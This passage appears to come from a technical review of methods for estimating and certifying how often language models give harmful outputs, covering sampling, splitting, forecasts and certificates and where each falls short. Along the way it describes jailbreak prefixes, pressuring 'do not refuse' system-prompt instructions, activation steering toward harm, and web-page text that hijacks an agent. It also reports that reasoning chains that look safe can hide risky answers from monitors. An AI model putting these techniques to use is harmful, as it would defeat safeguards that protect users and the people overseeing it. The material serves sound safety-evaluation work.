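| Llama 3.2 3B, ways to rob a bank | 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 10% | 1.3 × 10^−6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ways to rob a bank | 1.0 | 8.6% | 2.4% to 21% | 4 × 10^−9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tools for breaking into Wi-Fi | 1.0 | 10% | 2.7% to 24% | 6 × 10^−16 |

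In the first three rows, sampling found no harmful responses, while the search produced some. In one test, the search found an opening token that had a low probability but was consistently among the ten likeliest, and that led to a harmful answer. Developers can train a model on such examples. But judging by the widths of the intervals, sampling drew only 11 to 95 responses per setting, so a few thousand might have found the more likely failures too.

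In the last two rows, roughly one sampled response in ten was harmful, but the sound lower bound was more than ten million times smaller than that rate. A lower bound can prove that a model is dangerous if it is large, but it can't prove that a model is safe, because the texts that the search didn't reach may all be harmful. For Phi-4, the two methods together place the probability between 2 × 10^−14 and 26%, and the upper limit holds only with the stated confidence.

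### Sampling from a model that fails more often

A single test per request misses many of the harmful answers that open models can give. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 undisguised harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

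A trained classifier decided which responses counted as harmful, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such classifiers can make mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, then with 10,000 samples per request, about 63% of requests will appear to get a harmful answer even from a model that never gives one. Taking more samples does not remove this error.

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed for rare failures. The tester draws responses from a second model Q, the proposal, which fails more often than the served model P, and corrects for the difference:

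failure rate of P = average over texts y drawn from Q of (P(y)/Q(y) if y fails, and 0 otherwise)

The cautious version of the four-text model starts with B only 1% of the time and writes BX, the failure, with probability 0.008. A sample of 1,000 responses contains about 8 failures, give or take 3, so the relative error of the estimate is about 35%. If we instead sample from a proposal that starts with B half of the time, it writes BX with probability 0.4, and each BX counts as 0.008/0.4 = 0.02 of a failure. About 400 of 1,000 draws are BX, which gives an estimate of about 400 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.008. The relative error falls to about 4%. Plain sampling would need about 83 times as many responses to match it.

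The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many runs, as long as the proposal can produce every failure that P can. A single run may still be badly wrong. Suppose that AX is also unsafe, so the true rate is 0.0179, and that the proposal starts with B 99.9% of the time and writes AX once in 100,000 draws. In 99% of runs with 1,000 draws, AX never appears and the estimate is close to 0.008, less than half the true rate. In the other 1%, a single AX has a weight of 990 and pushes the estimate to nearly 1. The runs without AX look reliable, even though their estimates are wrong, because all their weights are the same.

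Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and point out that the observed weights cannot rule it out. If the proposal gives too little probability to some kind of failure, the sample probably contains no examples of it. A low spread among the weights is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a good estimate.

A mask can serve as a proposal when the failure is a pattern that an automaton can recognise. Boyd and colleagues restrict each token to those the pattern allows, and weight each text by the product of the total probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step. For the rule that texts in the original four-text model must end in X, masked sampling produces AX 90% of the time, with weight 0.01, and BX 10% of the time, with weight 0.8. The average weight is 0.009 + 0.08 = 0.089, which is the probability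 of satisfying the rule. In a test on GPT-2 that estimated how soon a sentence would end, this method had a sixth of the variance of plain sampling for the same computation.

Harm in general has no such pattern. Angell and colleagues create the proposal distribution by adding a vector to the served model's internal activations, which makes harmful answers more likely. To keep the importance weights moderate, they can mix this distribution with the served model's or switch back to the served model after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's parameters.

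Angell and colleagues used the same tool to show how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model reword each request 25 times without adversarial tricks. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B answers harmfully was about one in eight million, but for one rewording it was 28%. The smaller figure is hard to check by sampling, since 10,000 samples with no harmful answer only show that the rate is below about one in 3,000.

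Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events whose probabilities they could estimate independently. Their proposal distribution is a copy of the model, trained to produce the event and penalised for departing from the original at each token. For events with probabilities between 10^−7 and 10^−9, defined by which tokens a text contains, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training. With 128 samples per estimate on the smallest GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. This is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but a deployment limit would need a wide safety margin.

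### Copying promising drafts

Sequential Monte Carlo, which writes many weighted drafts in parallel, can also estimate the probability of rare failures. One form, called splitting, draws every token from the original model and changes only how many drafts continue from each prefix. Suppose a failure requires three steps in a row, each with probability 10%. Plain sampling finds about one failure in 1,000 responses. With splitting, about 100 of 1,000 drafts take the first step. The program copies these to make 500 drafts, and about 50 of them take the second step. It copies those to make 500 again, and about 50 of them fail. Each of the last 500 drafts has a weight of 0.1 × 0.1/500, or 0.00002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.00002 = 0.001.

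Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep the other drafts as well. At regular intervals, their program sorts the drafts into groups and gives each group about the same number of drafts without changing the group's total weight. It groups drafts by the model's internal activations at first, and later by how harmful the text already is. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, though a bad grouping makes it less accurate.

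As in constrained sampling, the method fails if no draft takes an unlikely first step, because there is then nothing to copy and the estimate is zero.

In one test, a small story-writing model continued a story about a cabinet, and a classifier checked the continuations for toxic text. With 14,336 samples per run, the best version of the method estimated the probability of toxic text as zero in 2.9% of 40 runs, whereas plain sampling would do so in about 84% of runs of that size. However, its variance was only about half that of plain sampling, and the typical error of a single run was still larger than the probability itself. Liu and colleagues rank the methods by their distance from a reference value of 1.24 × 10^−5, which comes from 13 toxic stories among about a million. The 95% interval for that value, 0.7 to 2.1 × 10^−5, contains the average estimates of all the serious competitors,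 so the ranking isn't reliable.

The evidence from larger models is clearer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to a request about illegal goods in 0.25% of 10,000 plain samples. With 1,024 samples, the new method estimated this rate as 0.31% on average. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, an older method that trains a helper function to guide the drafts towards harm, estimated zero in all five runs. Plain sampling with the same number of samples gives zero only about 8% of the time, so the guidance made the estimate worse.

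Samples from the original model also remain useful when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after the runs and reused the old samples. Their estimates stayed within about 2% of the reference in the best versions. The methods that had steered sampling towards the old definition gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had hardly sampled the texts that only the new definition counted as harmful.

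### Rare tokens and random prompts

Research on this problem began with a simpler case. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a small transformer ranks a particular token first on random prompts. Each prompt has one greedy next token, so only the prompt is random. They chose tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, established the true values with 4.3 billion prompts per setting, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 evaluations.

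One approach was importance sampling over prompts, which searches for prompts that produce the token. The other fits a distribution to the network's internal activations and extrapolates. Its main version splits each activation vector into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The result is correct only if the two parts are independent. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation. Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails if the search finds no prompt that triggers the token.

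Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that searching over prompts often returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The original scoring rule is undefined at zero, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu replaced the rule with one that accepts zeros and added a splitting method that works on activations. The splitting method often scored best when the rule penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the older extrapolation method scored best when the rule penalized underestimates much more, because it tends to overestimate. Both papers study one token after a random prompt, so their results don't carry over to whole sampled responses.

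Other methods vary the prompt but judge the whole response. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates tests on the kinds of input where a model tends to fail, and corrects with importance weights. It reports a relative standard error of about 1% for error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use splitting to estimate how often prompts lead to extremely long or repetitive responses. Their program keeps a fixed share of the prompts with the longest responses, varies them, and repeats, so a small probability becomes a product of larger ones. As few as 200 evaluations were enough, and the method needs no access to the model's internals, so they could apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the prompts are strings of tokens that an artificial random process generates, and the decoding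 is greedy. Eshra and colleagues caution that the results are not estimates of how often users would see the behaviour. (Certificates over prompt distributions face the same question of which prompts to include.)

### Forecasting failures that no test has found

A service may receive thousands of times as many queries as its developers tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the worst queries in a small test to the worst in a large deployment. For each test query, they measure the probability that a sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest probabilities, on a scale where a straight line means that the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries.

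Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a failure probability of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 13.8 and 9.2, so the tenfold increase in queries multiplied the value by two thirds. Applying the same factor for each further tenfold increase gives 6.1 and 4.1, so the forecast is a worst failure probability of about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000.

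Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, with four Anthropic models. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, it was that close in 72% of cases and too low in 34%. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, because the model can compute it in a single pass. But a harmful answer can take many other forms.

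Angell and colleagues put their own estimates for whole responses into a similar calculation, and the forecasts agreed well with results on unseen queries. But they used 30% of 7,725 queries to predict the other 70%, so the deployment was only about twice as large as the test.

These forecasts are not bounds, because they assume that the ten highest values already follow the same trend as the extremes and that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. If attackers find a new style of request after the test, neither the trend nor the fitted line applies to it.

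### Conformal methods

Conformal methods give an exact guarantee under a similar assumption. Suppose a filter gives every answer a risk score, and a developer has the scores of 99 acceptable answers from past use. If the next acceptable answer comes from the same source and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has exactly a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th smallest of the old scores. A filter that blocks everything above that score therefore blocks at most 5% of acceptable answers on average, however bad the scoring is. If the developer sets the threshold using the scores of harmful answers instead, the same argument can limit the share of harmful answers that get through.

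The guarantee is an average over calibration sets and future answers, so it may fail for a particular kind of prompt. A strict limit also requires many examples, with an error limit of one in a million taking at least 999,999 calibration answers unless the filter blocks everything. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) gives a method for deciding when to act on a language model's output that lets a developer monitor the guarantee continuously. It proves that the expected number of observations needed before the method can approve a threshold grows with the inverse square of the safety margin, and that no method can improve on this rate. Halving the margin therefore takes about four times as many observations.

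The basic guarantee assumes that the new answer could have come from the calibration data. Statisticians call such data exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the answers would not change their joint distribution. A change of model, a new group of users or an attacker who adapts to the filter breaks this assumption, and the stated 5% then no longer applies.

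## How far the guarantees reach

A conformal filter keeps its guarantee only while new answers resemble the calibration data. Each method's guarantee is also limited to certain prompts, a particular decoder and checker, and usually a maximum length, so it applies to a deployed model only if these match how the model is used.

### One prompt, many prompts, every prompt

BEAVER bounds the risk for one prompt at a time, so the bound no longer applies if a user changes a single word. An evaluator can cover more prompts by drawing them at random from a stated source, searching each one, and computing a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of risky prompts in that source.

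Wadhwa and colleagues did this with artificial attacks. They combined requests from safety benchmarks with system prompts, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. A program built each system prompt from a short paragraph that made the request look legitimate. After each sentence, it inserted each of 20 to 32 pressuring instructions, such as an order not to refuse, with 5% probability. This gave 10,000 possible prompts for the privacy task, 4,096 for code and 5,000 for toxicity. They drew 300 from each set and counted a prompt as risky if the search proved more than a 10% chance of a violation.

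| Task | Risky prompts among 300, lowest and highest of five models | Lower end of the 95% interval for the risky share |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 145 and 162 | 42.6% and 48.2% |
| Code | 97 and 155 | 27.1% and 45.9% |
| Toxicity | 54 and 281 | 13.8% and 90.3% |

For every model, then, at least 42% of the privacy prompts carry more than a 10% chance of revealing a real email address, at 95% confidence. (The paper's introduction gives this figure for all three tasks, but its own results support it only for privacy.)

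The calculation counts unsettled prompts as not risky, so only the lower end of the interval is a valid bound on the true share of risky prompts. An upper bound requires counting the prompts proved safe. On toxicity, the search proved 142 of 300 prompts safe for Qwen3-4B, so the true share lies between about 14% and 58%.

The evaluators could have checked every prompt instead of sampling. When the search runs in bulk, it takes about 0.4 seconds per privacy prompt and 4.7 seconds per code prompt. Checking all 10,000 privacy prompts would take a little over an hour per model, and checking all 4,096 code prompts would take about five hours. The result would then not need a confidence level, but it would still cover only the prompts that this program can generate.

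Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, certify a comparison between responses. Their method, LLMCert-B, takes prompts that differ only in a person's gender or race, puts the same random prefix before each, and uses a detector to check for bias across the responses. It repeats this with 50 prefixes to compute a 95% confidence interval for the probability that a set of responses is unbiased. The method uses three kinds of prefix. The first is 100 random tokens. The second mixes a known jailbreak, a text that gets models to ignore their safety training, with pieces of another jailbreak and changes about 1% of the tokens at random. The third adds noise to the model's internal vectors for the jailbreak, which is only possible with open models.

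The table gives results for 250 prompts about professions, with models from 2024 or earlier. The intervals are averages over the 250 certificates.

| Model | Unbiased without a prefix | Random tokens | Mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 0.92 to 1 | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 0.92 to 1 | 0.44 to 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 0.92 to 1 | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 0.93 to 1 | 0.92 to 1 |

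An ordinary test without prefixes finds almost no difference between these models, while the jailbreak certificates separate them clearly. The favourable certificates are still weak, because fifty draws without any bias give a lower bound of 0.93 on the rate of unbiased responses, which allows a bias rate of up to 7%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,700 draws for each set of prompts.

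LLMCert-B also can't distinguish bias spread evenly across prefixes from bias concentrated in a few, because it draws only one set of responses per prefix. A 4% rate could mean that every prefix has a 4% chance of eliciting bias, or that 4% of prefixes always elicit it. BEAVER's certificates separate these cases because its search bounds the risk for each prompt.

Neither kind of certificate covers an attacker who chooses the prompt. The random-token distribution contains every possible 100-token prefix, including every jailbreak of that length, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each prefix has a probability of about 10^−450. A jailbreak that always works would add only about that much to the measured failure rate, even though an attacker needs only one. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore describe their certificates as statements about average behaviour.

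Some guarantees hold for every prompt. The proof of a mask's guarantee doesn't use the prompt, and neither does the bound that Emde and colleagues prove for VALID, which limits the probability of each off-topic text by comparison with a guide model. But both guarantees depend on software around the network, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without that software. Wadhwa and colleagues give this as a reason to verify the model itself.

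### Changing the decoder

In the four-text model, the unsafe text BX has probability 0.08 at temperature 1, 0.011 at temperature 0.5 and 0.167 at temperature 2. Top-p sampling at 0.85 never produces it. A proven bound of 10% on the risk at temperature 1 therefore does not hold for the same network at temperature 2.

A weaker bound does carry over to top-p sampling. The decoder keeps tokens with a total probability of at least p, so rescaling multiplies each token's probability by at most 1/p. A text of T tokens therefore becomes at most (1/p)^T times as likely. At p = 0.9 and 32 tokens, this factor is 29, so a risk of at most 0.1% becomes at most 2.9%. At 1,000 tokens, the factor is about 10^46, which makes the bound too large to be useful. At p = 0.99, the factor is only 1.4 for 32 tokens, but about 23,000 for 1,000 tokens.

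It is better to verify the decoder that users will use. Wadhwa and colleagues reran their search on Qwen3-4B with several settings, using 300 prompts per task.

| Decoder | Code: risky, safe, open | Toxicity: risky, safe, open | Forward passes per code prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 103, 53, 144 | 52, 144, 104 | 1,134 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 98, 148, 54 | 44, 203, 53 | 531 |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 102, 189, 9 | 45, 234, 21 | 305 |
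| Greedy | 85, 215, 0 | 31, 269, 0 | 27 |

A sharper distribution has fewer likely texts, so the search settles more prompts with less work. Most of the newly settled prompts turn out to be safe. The number of risky code prompts barely changes until decoding is greedy, which suggests that the insecure completions are among the model's most likely ones.

Other measurements differ on how much the decoder matters. When Chaudhary and colleagues varied temperature and top-k for Mistral-7B, their average bounds barely changed. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found larger effects on single requests. He sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, at four temperatures with five random seeds each, and had another model label every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B,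 the share of requests whose label varied with the seed rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Yet full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, so a higher temperature doesn't always mean more harm. An average can stay the same while results for individual prompts change, in which case a certificate for one prompt is more fragile than one for an average.

### When the server changes the probabilities

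The proofs assume that the network is a fixed function, but the order in which a server adds numbers affects the rounding, which affects the probabilities. Thinking Machines sent one prompt to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

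In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. They ran prompts 50 times in batches with other prompts, on four kinds of chip and with models of up to 12 billion parameters. Of the ten likeliest tokens at each step, about 90% had probabilities that varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5 points. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved most. The scores moved by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens, so a rare token's probability can change by a similar ratio to a likely token's, even though the absolute change is tiny. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the spread of the top token's probability was 5 to 11 times as large in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, as in the standard format.

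These differences enter a bound through the product formula. If the server changes each token's probability by a factor of at most 1 + η, the probability of any set of T-token texts changes by a factor of at most (1 + η)^T. With η = 0.1%, this adds about 3% to a bound for 32 tokens and multiplies a bound for 1,000 tokens by 2.7. In practice the errors probably largely cancel, but a proof can't assume this. Two of BEAVER's runs with identical settings gave different verdicts for 3 to 6 of 300 prompts.

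Reusing stored results is another source of variation. Servers usually save the network's intermediate results for a prefix and reuse them when the next request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer (2026)* tested this on 80 tool-use tasks of about ten requests each, using greedy decoding and sending one request at a time so that other users' requests could not interfere. Without reuse, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability. With reuse, Qwen2.5-7B took a different course in 37.4% of tasks at 16-bit precision and in 82.5% at 4-bit precision. On separate single-question mathematics problems, reuse made some answers right and others wrong, but had no detectable net effect on accuracy.

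Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows generation. All 1,000 of Thinking Machines' responses were identical when its routines always added in the same order, but a test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version. Rounding is therefore a smaller obstacle than the choice of prompts. It matters most for proofs about greedy decoding, because such a proof covers only one text and a single changed token produces a different one.

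### What the checker misses

A bound on "the classifier flags the response" is not yet a bound on harm. Let h be the true rate of harmful responses, s the share of harmful responses that the checker flags, and f the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. Then

flagged rate = h × s + (1 − h) × f

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses this relation for models that grade other models' answers. Solving it for h gives the correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations (2025)* recommends:

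h = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.02, a flagged rate of 5% means a true rate of about 3.4%.

By the same relation, if the flagged rate is provably at most b, the true rate is at most b/s, where s is the fraction of true cases the detector flags. This holds however many false alarms the detector raises. In a test on 490 pairs of responses, LLMCert-B's detector found only half of the biased pairs that human annotators found. If it misses half of the cases here too, a certified probability of at least 0.92 that responses are unbiased by the detector's standard supports only about 0.84 by the annotators' standard.

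False alarms weaken a proof of danger. If the flagged rate is at least b and the false-alarm rate is f, the true rate is at least (b − f)/(1 − f). BEAVER's risky verdict means b = 10%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the verdict proves only that the true rate is at least about 5.3%, and with a false-alarm rate of 10% or more, it proves no harm.

Stricter limits on the true failure rate make the difficulty much worse. *Noisy but Valid (2026)* converts a tolerated true rate α into a threshold for the flagged rate, f + (s − f) × α. With the numbers above and α = 1%, the threshold is 2.88%, compared with 2% for a model that never fails. With α = one in a million, the threshold is 2.000088%, and an evaluator would have to know the false-alarm rate to within about one in a million to distinguish it from 2%.

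The error rates also depend on where the text comes from. Fiedler had Gemma 4 31B grade biology answers from two smaller models. The difference s − f was 0.18 on answers by Gemma 3 and 0.53 on answers by Qwen 2.5, where 1 is a perfect judge and 0 a useless one. The correction divides by s − f, so when s − f is small, a small calibration error becomes a large error in the result. In one case, using the same calibration for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. An attacker can also steer a model towards wordings that the checker handles badly, and error rates measured on ordinary text then no longer apply.

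Even a fixed set of responses can get different verdicts, depending on the judge or the threshold. Larsen found unstable labels for 32% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 70B as the judge, and for 27.3% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Wadhwa and colleagues found that raising the toxicity threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama 3.1 8B from 243 to 201 out of 318. Both sets of verdicts are sound, because each threshold defines toxicity differently.

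### Longer texts, reasoning and tools

The searches covered responses of 16 to 32 tokens, while Claude Fable 5.1 can write 128,000. A short limit suits some questions. In the code task, the line marked insecure comes right after the prompt, so 32 tokens usually contain it. But a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its answer, and each chain leads to a different distribution of answers. The total risk is an average over chains:

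P(unsafe answer) = sum over all chains c of P(c) × P(unsafe answer | c)

Wadhwa and colleagues wanted to know whether a harmless chain guarantees a harmless answer. There are far too many chains to search, so they sampled 50 for each of 10 prompts per task and searched the first 32 tokens of the answer after each chain.

| Model | Task | Chains that looked safe | Followed by an answer proved risky |
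|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Toxicity | 103 | 6 (5.8%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code | 49 | 11 (22%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Toxicity | 301 | 9 (3.0%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Code | 164 | 80 (49%) |

A toxicity chain counted as safe if the model decided in it to refuse, and a code chain counted as safe if its last block of draft code passed the checker. In the code cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft passed because it stopped before the line that the benchmark marks as insecure, and the model then added that line in its answer. The experiment therefore shows that reading the chain can miss the risk, but not that the model drafted safe code and then wrote something else.

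Combining sampled chains with searched answers can also give a bound for the whole response. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the answer had more than a 10% chance of containing a violation after 365 of 500 code chains. So on average, at least about 7.3% of the model's answers to these ten prompts are insecure, subject to sampling error in the chains. Proving safety this way is harder because a refusal has many possible wordings and each is unlikely. The search proved the answer safe for only one of the 301 chains in which the same model decided to refuse.

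Tools add text that the model did not sample. When an AI agent opens a web page, the page becomes part of its prefix, and neither the network nor the decoder assigns the page a probability. If the first token in the four-text model came from a web page, the page's author could write B, which would raise the risk of BX from 0.08 to 0.8. A guarantee for an agent has to either assume a distribution over such text or hold whatever the text is. Later turns of a conversation raise the same problem, because the user writes part of each new prefix.

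### Are the guarantees irrelevant to advanced systems?

These conditions support a pessimistic argument that the proofs cover small models in situations that hardly resemble the dangerous ones. The most capable models work for hours, write many thousands of tokens, use tools and face people who search for weaknesses. The harms that matter most, such as a hidden flaw in a large program, may escape any checker that reads the text. A search also needs the model's next-token probabilities, which outsiders often cannot get from a commercial service. A developer may need failure rates below one in a million, but the searches on toxicity left more than a fifth of the probability unresolved on average for every model.

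The argument is largely correct for proofs of safety that rely on search. Wadhwa and colleagues list the length limit, the tolerance and the fixed decoder as limitations of their method, and expect the computation it needs to grow steeply with longer responses. A faster search would still have to cover every prompt.

Proofs that a model is dangerous are less limited, because one realistic prompt is enough. If a model reveals private addresses in more than 10% of responses to a plausible attack, a developer has a reason to delay its release, whatever it does on other prompts. Sampling can usually find a failure rate this high too, with no limit on response length. The search's main advantages over sampling are that it gives certainty about the rate and, on tasks such as toxicity, reaches a verdict with fewer forward passes.

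Another reply, from Wadhwa and colleagues, is that ordinary tests depend on checkers too, so if the checkers are unreliable, all benchmarking is. This is a fair defence against the objection about checkers, but not against the one about length, because a tester can sample a 10,000-token response if the checker can judge it.

The best reply is that developers can design a system around a guarantee. They can fix the decoder, accept the overhead of reproducible arithmetic and restrict what reaches the outside world. An agent may reason for 100,000 tokens, but it can delete a file only by issuing a command. If a correct mask or a separate filter blocks that command, the agent cannot delete the file, whatever the prompt, the length of its reasoning or the capability of the model, and proving this does not require describing the network.

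This works only when harm has to pass through a channel narrow enough for a program to check. A list of permitted payments is such a channel, but a conversation, a research report or a large piece of software is not, because the harm lies in what the text means or does. An agent that can run arbitrary code can also delete a file without using the blocked delete command. How useful a guarantee is for an advanced system therefore depends less on the size of the network than on how much freedom developers give the system to act.
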